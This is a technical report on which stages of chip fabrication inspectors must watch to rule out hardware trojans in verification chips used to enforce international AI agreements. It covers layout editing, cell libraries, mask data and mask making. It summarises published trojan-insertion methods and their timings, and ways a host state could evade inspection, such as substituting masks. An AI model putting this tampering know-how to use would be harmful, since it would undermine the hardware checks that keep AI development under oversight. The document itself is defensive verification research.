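# Which stages of chip fabrication inspectors must watch to exclude hardware trojans

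## How a chip is made and what a hardware trojan is

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip that makes it leak information, fail, or behave differently from its design. Whoever runs the factory is well placed to add one. The finished product is a sealed package whose parts are too small to see with an ordinary microscope, and a trojan can stay inactive during every test the buyer runs. Most buyers accept this risk because they trust the factory, or trust that it would lose its customers if anyone caught it.

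Suppose two rival states agree on limits to AI and rely on a small verification chip to report whether each keeps to them. One, the host state, controls the factory that makes the chips. The other, the inspecting state (an international body could also fill this role), must satisfy itself that the chips match the design both sides approved, and it may send inspectors to live at the plant. What the inspectors should watch, and what they could not settle by watching, depends on how a chip is made.

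### From design to packaged chip

The example in this section is an invented but ordinary security chip, four millimetres on a side. It sits beside an AI server, receives readings of what the server's processors are doing, and signs them with a private key that never leaves the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can tell a genuine reading from a forged one. The chip contains a key store, a small processor with its start-up code, a circuit that computes signatures, a random number generator and a port for testing. It is made with a mature manufacturing process, the 28-nanometre generation, using around forty masks.

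Engineers write the design in a hardware description language, which resembles program code. Software translates it into a netlist, which lists standard cells (small ready-made circuits such as inverters) and the connections between them. More software then places each cell and draws the wires. The resulting layout file, usually in a format called GDSII, holds the outline and position of every shape on every layer. The copy that both states approve is the reference layout. It does not specify how much of an impurity a machine should put into the silicon inside a given shape, or at what temperature. The foundry, a factory that makes chips from designs supplied by others, makes those choices.

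The foundry cannot print the layout unchanged. The printing light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, much longer than the width of the smallest features, so corners come out round and line ends come out short. Software distorts the shapes in advance to compensate, adds filler shapes, and divides the result into simple pieces that a mask-writing machine accepts. A mask shop uses this mask data to make the masks (also called photomasks or reticles), which are quartz plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. Even without tampering, an inspector who compared a mask with the reference layout would find differences nearly everywhere.

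Production starts on blank wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across, which travel in lots of up to 25. One wafer has room for roughly 4,000 copies of the example chip, each called a die, so a full lot carries about 100,000 dies before losses.

Every patterned layer goes through much the same cycle. A machine coats the wafer with light-sensitive resist, a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto it, a developer washes part of the resist away, and another machine etches the bare areas or implants ions in them. Implanting ions is called doping, and these impurities set how the transistors conduct. At each step the machine follows a recipe, which is its stored settings for dose, time, temperature and so on. The first layers form the transistors, and the later ones form the wiring, which is made of copper lines in perhaps nine levels, separated by insulation and joined by vertical plugs. Fabrication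 takes several hundred steps over two or three months. Each layer covers the one before, so a transistor that an instrument could image one day may be permanently buried under insulator a week later.

The next step is wafer sort, an electrical test of every die on the uncut wafer. A machine lowers fine needles onto the contacts and runs test patterns to find defective dies. At about this point, each chip also gets its individual contents. Equipment blows tiny fuses that fix certain options permanently, loads a key or has the chip generate its own, and closes the test port. A saw then separates the dies, and an assembly house packages the good ones and tests them again. In the commercial industry, different firms often do these jobs. The trade association SEMI lists mask shops, foundries, and assembly and test houses among the participants in making a single chip, and warns that no single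 company can see the whole supply chain.

### What a trojan consists of and what it alters

Engineers divide a trojan into a trigger, the condition that sets it off, and a payload, what it then does. Some trojans have no trigger and act from the first power-up. *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a US National Security Agency report on assurance for military chips, counts a simple change in the operating environment as a sufficient trigger. A trigger makes the trojan useful by letting its owner choose when it acts, and it also defeats ordinary testing. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester that tries a billion numbers a second needs up to 585 years to find it.

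The worst payloads for the example chip are hard to notice. The chip could leak its private key, which would let the host state sign any record it likes. It could also draw its random numbers from a set small enough for the host state to search, or sign false readings when triggered. Making the chip fail outright is less useful for cheating, though a state that wanted to discredit the whole arrangement might do it.

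How a trojan can be found depends more on what the foundry altered than on the payload. The most obvious alteration is an added circuit, with extra cells in a spare corner and wires to reach them. This leaves shapes on several layers that have no counterpart in the reference layout. A subtler alteration is to swap one standard cell for another with the same outline but a different function, so that little or nothing around it has to move. Both alterations change the chip's geometry, so an inspector with good enough images of the right layers could in principle find them by comparing the images with the reference layout.

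Changing the doping leaves the wires and gates in place and alters only the impurities in the silicon, so that a transistor is stuck on or off. Changing the process settings leaves both the masks and the shapes correct but alters a dose or time in a recipe, so comparing shapes would not reveal it. This method is usually imprecise, because a recipe acts on everything the mask leaves open, across the wafer. It suits a payload such as early wear-out better than one that must target a single gate.

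The last class is changes to the chip's programming after manufacture. The silicon is exactly what both states agreed on, but the fault lies in the fuses, the stored code or the keys. For example, someone could leave a test port open, or secretly keep a copy of each private key when it is loaded. Copying the keys is not strictly a trojan, since the chip itself is unaltered, but the inspecting state is just as badly off.

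### Why AI agreements run into this problem

The demand for such chips comes from proposals for verifying agreements on AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three rely on hardware, through security features inside the AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, and sensors that record measurements such as power draw. The layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but the authors think the hardware layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research has advanced considerably. One difficulty they name with the features inside AI chips is that the verifying side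 may distrust the chips' designers and manufacturers, especially in any arrangement between the United States and China.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a verification option that also depends on how chips are made. AI chips would report their own location by answering signed queries from servers around the world. This works only if the chips leave the factory with the right mechanism inside and the private key stays private, because a cheat who has the key can fake the location.

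Whichever side makes the verification hardware, the other side has to check it. The inspecting state could make its own, and Baker and colleagues agree that a verifier has simpler options for equipment it owns, such as buying from suppliers it trusts. But taps and sensors have to sit in the inspected state's data centres, and that state would fear hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state scan the devices, tear down a random sample, and oversee manufacture and assembly.

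Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to check hardware from an untrusted maker, which could be used alone or together. One is to take a random sample of finished chips apart layer by layer (delayering) and image the layers. The other is to oversee manufacturing. They class both as technically ambitious. A treaty's drafters would have to decide how far to rely on each check at each stage of fabrication.

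Inspectors may be in the factories anyway, to track AI chips. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It provides for monitoring AI chip production, and its notes suggest starting with memory production, logic die fabrication, and the later steps through server assembly. The drafters think this is feasible because the supply chain is so narrow, with perhaps two or three plants able to run the process behind most AI chips. They want to keep chips from going missing, which is much easier than verifying what is inside them, because inspectors can count chips without checking whether they have been tampered with.

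### The adversary who owns the plant

The setting rests on three assumptions. Both states have examined the design and accept the reference layout as free of trojans. The host state controls the whole plant, including its staff, machines, software and records, along with the mask shop and the packaging line. The inspectors have a right to be there, so the host state cannot simply turn them away.

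The first assumption, that the design is agreed and clean, is generous. Baker and colleagues divide hardware verification into two tasks: checking that the manufactured layout matches the claimed one, and checking that the claimed layout implements the claimed design. The assumption removes the second task.

The second assumption is much harsher than the usual one in factory security, which is that the attacker is a single rogue employee. A rogue employee has to get past colleagues, access controls, machine logs and routine measurements, all run by people who want to catch the culprit. Standard advice relies on this. SemiWiki's *Semiconductor Hardware Security Assurance*, an industry guide, recommends trusted mask handling, divided responsibilities and authenticated test programs. But dividing responsibilities achieves little when everyone who shares them answers to the same government, and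 logs are only as reliable as the people who keep them. Baker and colleagues point out that in a coordinated state effort, designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users can all collude against the verifier, which rules out the usual method of trusting some of them. Many of the security experts they interviewed remarked on how far this was from the threats they normally consider.

The NSA report gives a way to measure the gap by sorting attacks on chips into three levels of assurance, based on the resources they require and what the attacker gains.

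| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One available point, such as a foreign-owned supplier | One difficult point, or several available ones | Several difficult points, such as people in different fabrication jobs |
| Technology | Already public | Shown to be practical, though not publicly available | Feasible, though perhaps nobody has built it |
| Effort | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 work-years | A national programme |

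The NSA's report puts the corruption of several people in different fabrication jobs at level 3 because it would be so expensive for an outside spy service. A host state can simply order them to cooperate. The same report treats any number of nationals of a high-threat country, working in parts of the supply chain, as a single available point of access, which is level 1. Access is therefore about as easy as it gets for a host state. The remaining obstacles are technology and effort, which a state can supply through a national programme. Changes that require coordinated tampering at several process steps, which a military buyer might reasonably consider remote threats, are therefore ordinary threats when the host state is the attacker.

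The host state could also trigger a trojan easily, because it will run the chips in its own data centres, where it chooses their inputs, voltage and temperature.

It does face some limits. It cannot alter the reference layout after both sides have approved it. It must also find people to do the work, and probably needs more of them for each extra stage it tampers with. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes to depend on the number and loyalty of these accomplices. The inspectors' presence, the third assumption, is also an advantage that commercial buyers seldom have.

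### Threats by stage in the NSA's catalog

Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) distinguishes attack methods specific to one part of a chip's life from those that apply more widely. The most recent official attempt to sort these attacks comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its list of reports in this field, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, includes two publications dated 25 August 2026 on application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips built for one purpose, like the example chip. The first is a Threat Catalog, and the second is a guide to best practices at level 1.

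The catalog sorts possible compromises into 18 categories and pairs them with countermeasures. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) names four of the categories: design requirements, IT systems, design software, and circuit blocks licensed from third parties. Any of the four can compromise the design before a foundry receives it. The chip-technology company Rambus gives a fuller list of the points of compromise in the companion guide, which may not match the catalog's categories one for one. Nine of its 17 entries come before the handover to the foundry and run from design requirements to physical design. The other eight are tapeout (the handover itself), wafer manufacturing, test, personalization (the loading of keys and settings), dicing, packaging, delivery and user documentation.

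Assuming a clean design eliminates most of the first nine entries. IT systems stay, because the host state runs the foundry's computers, which hold the mask data and recipes. The remaining entries vary widely in scope. "Wafer manufacturing" alone covers several hundred steps and most of the ways to physically alter a chip.

The guidance fits a treaty imperfectly in other respects. It starts with suppliers that the US government has accredited as trusted, but the inspecting state has no such suppliers at the plant. Rambus reports that the guidance mostly leaves confidentiality aside as a separate concern, but for a verification chip a leaked key is close to the worst outcome. For ASICs, NSA so far lists guidance only for level 1, the lowest of three levels, although it has published guides for all three on field-programmable gate arrays, chips that the user configures after purchase. NSA reserves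 level 2 for systems whose failure would have grave consequences, and level 3 for those whose failure could threaten the existence of the US government. A chip that underpins an agreement on the most dangerous AI systems would plausibly belong at level 2 or 3.

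## Handing the layout file to the foundry

### What the foundry receives and what it changes

The layout file that a customer sends to a foundry is usually incomplete. Its standard cells come from a library that the foundry or a licensed firm supplies, and the design software needs only each cell's outline and connection points. Tech Design Forum's *Fast, accurate layout merging for SoC flows* describes how full layouts later replace these outlines, when software assembles the pieces of a chip into one file. Bloom, Narahari and Simha note in *Fab Forensics* that some licensed circuit blocks also arrive as finished mask layers, to be merged with the customer's file.

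Many customers therefore never see the inside of the cells they use. Europractice, a service that gives European universities and small firms access to commercial foundries, can obtain the full cell layouts for processes run by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, but only for customers with a firm plan to manufacture. TSMC's review can take up to three months.

The foundry then edits the assembled file to suit its own machines. Bloom and colleagues describe how it adds, removes and modifies shapes, for example by widening lines that are too thin for the machines to print. It also adds small dummy pieces of material, called fill, to sparse areas so that each layer has a similar density throughout. Optical correction, which TSMC's *Mask Services* lists as routine, comes later, in the mask data.

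All these legitimate differences from the submitted file make malicious ones harder to notice. The foundry's later checks do not help much, since they compare masks and wafers with the edited file. Bloom and colleagues point out that ordinary mask inspection looks for defects caused by contamination and would miss an alteration made at an editing workstation.

### Adding a circuit to a finished layout

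Anyone adding a circuit to a finished layout must find empty space for the extra cells, reach the wire that carries the target signal, and route wires between the two. *ICAS* (IC Attack Surface), by Trippel, Shin and colleagues, turns these three tasks into quantities that software can measure from a layout file. An earlier version of the study, *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), gives the details.

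ICAS measures empty space on the grid of sites where the cells sit, listing every group of adjoining empty sites. It also counts a site as empty if it holds only a filler cell, an inactive cell that the foundry could delete without affecting the chip. Working cells typically occupy only 60 to 70 per cent of the sites, because the wiring needs room.

ICAS calculates how much of the target wire's surface other wires and components block. Four of a wire's six sides lie within its own layer, so blockage in that layer makes up two thirds of the score, and blockage above and below makes up the rest. The measurement also covers wires up to two gates upstream, since a trojan could tamper with the signal there. For the routing task, ICAS measures the distance from each gap to the nearest exposed point on a target wire and compares it with the chip's average wire length. A wire much longer than average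 might deliver its signal too late.

A trojan counts as possible if the gap is big enough, the target wire is not completely blocked and, where timing matters, the connecting wire is within three standard deviations of the average length. Trippel and colleagues applied this test to four published designs:

| Trojan | Cells added | Grid sites needed |
|---|---|---|
| A2, analog version | 2 | 20 |
| Privilege escalation | 25 | 342 |
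| A2, digital version | 91 | 1,444 |
| Key leak | 187 | 2,553 |

Researchers generated 60 layouts of one open-source processor for a 45-nanometre process, varying the cell density, the clock speed and the time allowed for a signal to switch. Packing the cells to 90 per cent density removed many, but not all, of the large gaps. Tighter timing helped only in some conditions. They then laid out the processor and two other circuits with and without the best filling defence available at the time. It reduced the number of ways to insert a trojan, but across the study, the defences that had any effect still left between tens and thousands.

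The inspecting state could use the same software to choose a layout for the verification chip that has few openings. It should treat the scores with some caution, though. ICAS assumes the attacker will leave the existing cells where they are, because moving them takes time and risks errors. That assumption is reasonable for a rogue employee with a deadline, but a host state could spend months moving cells.

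Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, showed that even the deadline is not much of an obstacle. They designed a 65-nanometre chip with four cryptographic cores, then attacked their own finished layout. In each core they added a circuit that switches on when an encryption ends and varies the chip's power draw according to the secret key, two bits at a time. They had chosen dense versions of the cores, in which cells already filled roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the space. They left the original cells in place and had to remove only filler cells.

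The attack took 1 hour and 11 minutes of computing. Reconstructing the netlist from the layout took 17 minutes, estimating the chip's speed and power took 48, and inserting all four trojans with a standard software function for late design corrections took 6. The total leaves out the time to find the wires that carry the key, because Perez and Pagliarini thought it depended too much on the attacker's skill to estimate. A host state would need little of that time, because it has already studied the design.

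A foundry made the chip, and the trojans leaked the key on all 25 samples tested. In the fastest core, the signal had steps of about 60 microamperes instead of the planned 200, because the software had to spread the added cells among distant gaps, but it was still readable. Perez and Pagliarini consider the chance of detecting the trojans from the chip's input and output signals effectively zero, since the chip computes everything correctly. They expect that delayering would reveal the trojans, because they added so many cells and wires, and careful power measurements might too.

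In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues added a trojan of the same name to a processor. It needs as little as one extra gate and works partly in the analog domain. Charge builds up on a tiny capacitor when a chosen wire switches unusually often, and at a threshold the circuit flips the stored bit that separates ordinary programs from privileged ones. On their 65-nanometre test chip, A2 took up less than 0.08 per cent of the area and delayed the wire it tapped by about 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock period of roughly 4,000 picoseconds. Its simulated power draw was half a microwatt or less, while the whole chip drew between 6 and 24 milliwatts.

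The trojan worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it. Yang and colleagues concluded that power and temperature measurements were very unlikely to reveal one gate among 100,000, and that the gate would look much like its neighbours even under an electron microscope.

These results are about finished chips, where a small trojan is hard to find because measurements are noisy. Comparing two layout files involves no such noise. Software can list every shape that appears in only one file, so it would find A2's single gate as readily as the 187 cells of the key leak. This makes trojans unusually easy for the inspecting state to find at the file stage, provided that it can account for the honest edits.

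### Trojans inside the cell library

Comparing files won't reveal a trojan that is already in the reference layout. Two papers from July 2026 show how a foundry could put one there through the cell library.

In *LIB-TRAP*, Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) consider a foundry that supplies cells with a dormant extra part. Their example is a buffer, a cell that only strengthens a signal. The altered buffer has an extra input tied to ground, so it behaves normally. The library's own data describe this altered version, so the customer has no data on an unaltered buffer for comparison. During fabrication, the foundry substitutes a version whose extra input is live, and a signal there can force the output high.

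In a 32-nanometre library, the change enlarged the buffer from 2.03 to 2.29 square micrometres. An encryption circuit built with the tampered library had 14,683 cells instead of 14,681, and its area grew by less than a hundredth of one per cent. Activating one or ten of the altered buffers did not change the area. Machine-learning classifiers that used totals such as area and power did poorly at telling clean designs from infected ones. For a treaty, however, this method has a weakness, because the live input needs a wire to a neighbouring cell and that wire is missing from the approved layout.

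*An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes trojans that avoid the extra wire because the whole trojan, including the trigger, is inside the cell from the start. The netlist does not change. The team tried this on four designs with between 1,990 and 160,756 gates. Infecting 20 cells added 3.63 per cent to the area of the smallest design and 0.05 per cent to that of the largest. Random tests with up to 100,000 inputs, statistical tests aimed at rare conditions, machine-learning detectors and a formal check that two netlists are equivalent all failed to expose the trojans.

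The last two failures are less alarming than they look, because those methods examine the netlist, which is clean. The evidence is inside the cells, where none of the tested methods looked. A single cell is small enough to check completely. Software can reconstruct its transistor circuit from the shapes in its layout and compare that circuit with the cell's intended function. There is no legitimate reason for a buffer to contain memory, for example. A library may hold about a thousand different cells, and checking each one once covers every copy on the chip, as long as the copies are identical.

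The reference layout must therefore contain the complete cells and the full layouts of any memories or other ready-made blocks. The inspecting state needs these before it approves anything, but the foundry may resist sharing them because they are commercial secrets. One way to avoid this problem is to use a published library, such as the open-source one for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, which Dharavath and colleagues used as their second test case. However, the chip would be much larger than at 28 nanometres.

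### Defences that need an ignorant foundry

Some well-known defences are meant to stop the foundry from understanding what it is making. In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted factory adds some or all of the wiring, so the first foundry sees the cells but not how they connect. Logic locking adds gates that make the chip malfunction until someone loads a secret key, and camouflaging disguises what individual cells do.

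These methods have problems even in their usual commercial setting. Perez and Pagliarini call split manufacturing powerful against trojans but impractical for large-scale production. Yang and colleagues are more sceptical, citing research that recovered up to 96 per cent of the missing wires by using knowledge of how layout software arranges cells. A2 also alters a storage cell, which stays in the part of the chip made by the untrusted foundry. Yang and colleagues thought that moving even the lowest wiring layer to the trusted factory might stop A2, but as of 2016 nobody had demonstrated a chip made that way.

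The objection is more basic for a treaty chip, because the host state has approved the design and therefore has the netlist and knows which wire carries the private key. Hiding the design from the host state would defeat the joint review, and a state is unlikely to install a chip in its own data centres if it cannot establish what the chip does. The inspecting state could produce a new layout of the same design just before manufacture to try to limit what the host state knows about the layout. Judging by Perez and Pagliarini's result, that might delay the host state by an hour or so.

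Split manufacturing has one benefit that does not depend on secrecy. If the inspecting state's own factory adds the upper wiring, the host state cannot alter those layers during manufacture. But the host state still makes the transistors in its own plant, and it now has to worry about what the other factory added, so both factories would need inspection.

### Filling the gaps and guarding the wires

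Other defences make the layout physically harder to alter, and these still work when the foundry knows the design. One is to fill the empty sites with working cells connected to a self-test, which fails if any are removed. Yang and colleagues point out that this protects the chip only if the filling is complete and the test covers every cell. However, complete filling leaves too little room for wiring. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) takes 95 per cent as the feasible maximum, which can still leave room for A2, since it needs only 20 sites.

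Filling can also make a chip leak more power while idle. Perez and Pagliarini say that stopping their method would require a density above 95 per cent, and that the added cells could raise this leakage by 40 to 50 per cent. They doubt that commercial firms would accept this. A verification chip has little need to be fast or economical, so its designers could probably accept it.

*T-TER* protects the wires instead of the empty space. Trippel and colleagues surround each security-critical wire with guard wires on all sides, so that a trojan has nowhere to attach. In a 45-nanometre test design, they protected the processor's privilege signal, the 128 bits of an encryption key and one other signal. The guard wires blocked 100 per cent of the targeted wires' surface and left no place to connect A2 to those signals. They added less than 1 per cent to power use and signal delay.

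A foundry could still cut a guard wire or move it aside. The subtlest change is a small detour, which lengthens a guard wire on the lowest wiring layers by only 0.28 micrometres. Trippel and colleagues propose sending an electrical pulse down the wire and timing its reflections, as engineers do to locate faults in cables. The detour adds about two femtoseconds to the one-way travel time, slightly less than the 2.6-femtosecond error of the best laboratory instruments. Repeating the measurement averages out the error, and they calculate that at most 24 measurements would give 99 per cent confidence. They simulated this check but did not try it on a real chip.

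The method suits the example chip, whose critical wires are mostly around the key store, the signing circuit and the random number generator. It is much less suitable for a design where nearly every wire is critical. It also covers only added circuits and depends on someone choosing the right wires to guard.

Trippel and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap. An attacker with unlimited time and resources could reconstruct the design, add a trojan and lay out the whole chip again, including the guard wires. They exclude this case because fabrication contracts leave too little time for it. A host state has the time, but its new layout would differ from the reference layout in many places. Filling and guard wires are therefore most useful when inspectors also compare images of the mask or chip with the reference layout. The host state would have to make a large alteration instead of a small one,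 and even mediocre images should reveal it.

### Checking the files

A file check starts by confirming that both states have the same file. They can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from the whole file. With a modern hash function, nobody knows how to construct a second file that gives the same number. Each state keeps its own copy of the reference layout, and anyone can recompute the hash later from another copy. But once the foundry merges in a cell or adds one piece of fill, the hash changes completely, and the new hash cannot be used to tell whether the edit was harmless.

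Bloom and colleagues tried to deal with this by recording the edits. In their scheme, a security chip in each workstation signs a log of every change, the foundry returns the log to the customer, and the masks print the final hash onto the manufactured chip. They assume that the foundry's owner is honest, though individual employees might cheat, and that nobody tampers with the workstation hardware. These assumptions fail when the host state owns the workstations, because it could sign a clean log and print the correct hash beside an altered circuit. Sending the edits back to the customer is still a good idea, since the inspecting state can then check them without trusting whoever made them.

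The best way to check the foundry's merging and filling is for the inspecting state to repeat it. The state takes the submitted layout, the cell library and the foundry's software settings, merges and fills the layout on its own computers, and compares the result with the foundry's file shape by shape. The two files should be identical. This requires the foundry to disclose its settings, and both sides must agree on software that gives the same output every time.

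If an exact repeat is impossible, the inspecting state can test the differences against rules. Fill should touch no wire and form no transistor. Wilson, of the software firm Mentor Graphics, and Chiu, of TSMC, describe a procedure that keeps fill in a separate file until it is needed, which would make this easy to check. Fill can also affect nearby wires without touching them, so the inspecting state should recalculate the signal timing with the fill in place. It can also reconstruct the netlist from the edited file and compare it with the approved netlist. This comparison would miss a wire made so thin that it wears out early, because every connection is still there, so the rules must also limit how far the foundry may move the edge of any shape.

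It would be simpler to have the foundry finish its edits before anyone approves the layout. Both states would then examine the merged and filled file, adopt it as the reference layout and hash it. Any later change other than optical correction would be a violation, so nobody would have to argue about which edits were legitimate.

Commercial practice already comes close to this. In its customer guide *Verifying Your Data*, the mask maker Compugraphics encourages customers to approve the final data before manufacture, and it prefers to send the data back as a file they can keep. TSMC introduced an online service for reviewing mask data, which some customers had previously flown to Taiwan or California to see. For a treaty, a file is much better than an online view, because the host state controls what its servers display.

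These checks take little computing time. Extracting the netlist of Perez and Pagliarini's chip took 17 minutes, and ICAS needed at most 18 minutes for each of its processor layouts. Even if the example chip took a hundred times as long, each job would finish in less than two days, and the states would have to run it only once per design. The inspecting state can do this at home with its own software.

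Inspectors can thus use files and computers to establish that the agreed layout contains no added circuit, down to a single gate, and no library cell that does more than it should. They cannot check doses or temperatures this way. They also cannot prove that the foundry used the agreed file, since the host state could submit a clean layout for approval and make the masks from a different one.

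## Preparing mask data and making the masks

The masks are the first physical objects made from the layout file. If they match the reference layout, and the plant uses only those masks to pattern the wafers, the host state cannot add a circuit or swap a cell. Inspectors can check the masks quite thoroughly, but making sure that the plant uses no others is much harder.

### Why a correct mask looks wrong

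A scanner shines light through the mask and shrinks the pattern fourfold onto the wafer. Its lens catches only part of the light that the mask scatters, and the part it misses carries the finest detail. Engineers estimate the narrowest line that a scanner can print in a dense pattern with a short formula:

width = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture (how wide a cone of light the lens catches), and k₁ is a process factor that gets smaller as the printed features approach the limit of the optics. With a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. The best 193-nanometre scanners have an NA of 1.35, which puts the limit at about 36 nanometres. The tightest wiring in a 28-nanometre process has lines about 45 nanometres wide, which gives a k₁ of 0.31. This close to the limit, a square prints as a round dot, and the width of a line depends on what lies next to it.

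Software compensates for this in a step called optical proximity correction. It cuts the outline of each shape into short segments, moves them in or out, simulates the print, and repeats until the simulated shape is close to the intended one. Corners gain small squares, and line ends widen into hammerheads. The software also adds assist features, bars too thin to print on their own, beside an isolated line to make it print like a line in a dense group.

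Newer software works backwards from the desired image to a mask that would produce it, often with curved shapes that look nothing like a circuit. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group for electron-beam mask making, more than 90 per cent of respondents thought chipmakers used this method on at least a few critical layers (Semiconductor Digest, 2022). In a later survey, 77 per cent said leading mask shops could handle at least a limited number of curved masks in volume production by the end of 2026 (eBeam Initiative, 2025).

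Assist features make it harder for an inspector to spot an added circuit. Both put shapes on the mask that have no counterpart in the reference layout, and a mask may hold millions of assist features.

### Checking the corrected data

The inspecting state could rerun the correction on its own computers, as it can with merging and filling, and compare the results. The computing time is manageable. Semiconductor Digest reports an older survey that put mask data preparation at 19 hours for processes between 11 and 15 nanometres. But the state would need the foundry's correction settings, which are valuable trade secrets.

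Simulating the printed image requires less disclosure. The standard method calculates the brightness at each point on the wafer as a weighted sum:

I(x, y) = Σ wₖ |(hₖ ∗ M)(x, y)|²

M is the mask pattern. Each hₖ describes one way the lens and light source blur it, wₖ is the weight of that contribution, and ∗ is convolution, the blurring operation. The resist reacts wherever the brightness passes a threshold, so the contour where brightness equals the threshold predicts the printed outline. The inspecting state measures how far this outline lies from the edges in the reference layout. For an untampered mask, the gap should be a few nanometres at most, and the assist features should not appear in the predicted outline. An added wire would appear as an outline where the layout has nothing.

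The optical part of the model can be calculated from physics and the scanner's settings, but the threshold has to come from measurements on test wafers. Inspectors should make those measurements themselves, because a false threshold could make a real shape vanish from the simulation. They should also simulate a wide range of doses and focus settings, because the plant controls the dose, and a bar that stays just below the threshold at the declared dose might print at a higher one.

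Simulation is much less useful for detecting small distortions. If someone thinned a wire by two or three nanometres so that it wore out early, the change could be within the model's error.

Another approach is to reverse the correction. In *ML-Enabled Assured Microelectronics Manufacturing*, a University of Southern California patent application, Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021) propose removing the correction from a reconstructed layout and comparing the result with the original design. They start from images taken during production, but the same step could start from mask data. Many different masks print nearly the same image, so the reversal has no unique answer, and simulating forwards is the better main check. Reversal would help afterwards if inspectors found a suspicious shape and wanted to know what circuit it belonged to.

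The last data step splits the corrected shapes into rectangles and trapezoids for the mask writer. It is easy to check because the pieces must add up exactly to the corrected shapes. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper from a working group of the US National Defense Industrial Association, notes that mask makers already have utilities for comparing the writer's file with the layout. For finer processes, mask makers may distort the shapes again to offset errors in mask making, and inspectors at a leading-edge plant would have to model this extra correction too. TMCnet (2020) reports that its use nearly tripled in a year for processes below 16 nanometres.

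### From data to a finished plate

Photronics' *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the usual process at one of the world's largest mask makers. A machine exposes the pattern on a coated quartz blank, and developing and etching transfer it to the layer beneath. The mask maker then inspects the plate for defects and checks that it matches the customer's data, repairs it, cleans it, attaches a protective film and inspects it again.

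Electron beams write the finest masks. Older electron-beam writers use a single beam to draw one rectangle at a time, so complicated shapes take longer. According to Semiconductor Digest, multi-beam writers can print any shape in the same time, and laser writers typically produce most of the masks made each year.

Ordinary inspection compares the copies of a die on the mask with one another, or compares the whole mask with the database the mask maker used to write it. A trojan in every copy would pass the first comparison, and one already in the database would pass both. The inspecting state therefore has to compare the mask with its own verified copy of the mask data.

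Inspectors must also check the mask after any repair, because a machine that removes stray material or deposits missing material at a chosen spot could equally well alter a good mask. A thin protective film, called a pellicle, is held a few millimetres from the pattern so that dust landing on it stays out of focus. An electron microscope cannot image the pattern through the film, so inspectors need to take their sharpest images before it goes on and inspect the mask optically afterwards. The mask is then stored in a protective pod until the wafer plant needs it.

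Leading-edge plants print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and reflects off the mask instead of passing through it. An inspection tool that uses a different wavelength can miss flaws in the mask's mirror that would print onto the chip. Fujimura and Willis (2024), in *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry*, report that industry experts estimated that 30 per cent of EUV masks were inspected at the printing wavelength in 2023 and expected this to reach 63 per cent in 2026. The example chip needs no EUV masks, so it avoids this problem.

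### The case for watching the masks

Mask making is the stage where inspectors can check the most product by examining the fewest objects. A scanner can print an area of 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, so a mask for the example chip has room for 48 copies of the die, and about 83 exposures cover a wafer. Printing all the layers on a 25-wafer lot takes roughly 83,000 exposures through the same 40 masks. Features on the masks are also four times larger than on the wafer, and they stay visible, while each layer of the chip is covered by the next.

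Inspectors have to examine each whole mask. A trojan in only one of the 48 copies would affect about 2 per cent of the chips, and an inspector who checked only a few copies on each mask could easily miss it.

Checking every mask is practical even for an advanced chip. The writing times below are survey averages for electron-beam writers. The single-beam figure comes from Semiconductor Digest's older survey, and the multi-beam figure comes from TMCnet's report of the 2020 survey. The machine times are upper limits, since lasers write many of the coarser masks. Foundries keep mask prices confidential, so the costs are rough estimates.

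| | 28-nanometre process | Leading-edge process |
|---|---|---|
| Masks in a set | About 40 | About 80 |
| Average writing time per mask | 8.3 hours | 12.1 hours |
| Time for one machine to write the set | Up to 14 days | Up to 40 days |
| Cost of the set | $1–2 million | More than $10 million |

Commercial schedules leave little time for extra checks. Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first several masks of a set within 24 hours of receiving the data, although Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* gives an average of 11 days per mask for processes between 7 and 11 nanometres. Two states ordering one set of masks for a treaty could allow a few extra weeks.

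The low cost of masks also helps the host state. The average mask at 28 nanometres costs perhaps $40,000, and a small trojan requires substitute masks only for the layers it changes. Some of these could be implant masks, which determine where the doping goes and so can carry a doping trojan.

### Ways round a clean mask

The plant could swap a mask after the inspectors have approved it. NDIA notes that mask makers periodically replace worn masks, which gives an attacker a chance to feed altered data into the process. It considers a direct attack on a finished mask less likely, because the attacker would need accomplices to get the mask past inspection. However, a host state can supply those accomplices.

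It could also keep a second set of masks and use it for only some of the wafers. The approved masks would then be genuine, in regular use, and available for inspection at any time. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) base their threat model on this possibility in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope*. In their example, a foundry uses a separate mask to put a trojan into a small fraction of a batch of bank smart cards. They conclude that taking a few chips apart cannot clear the whole batch.

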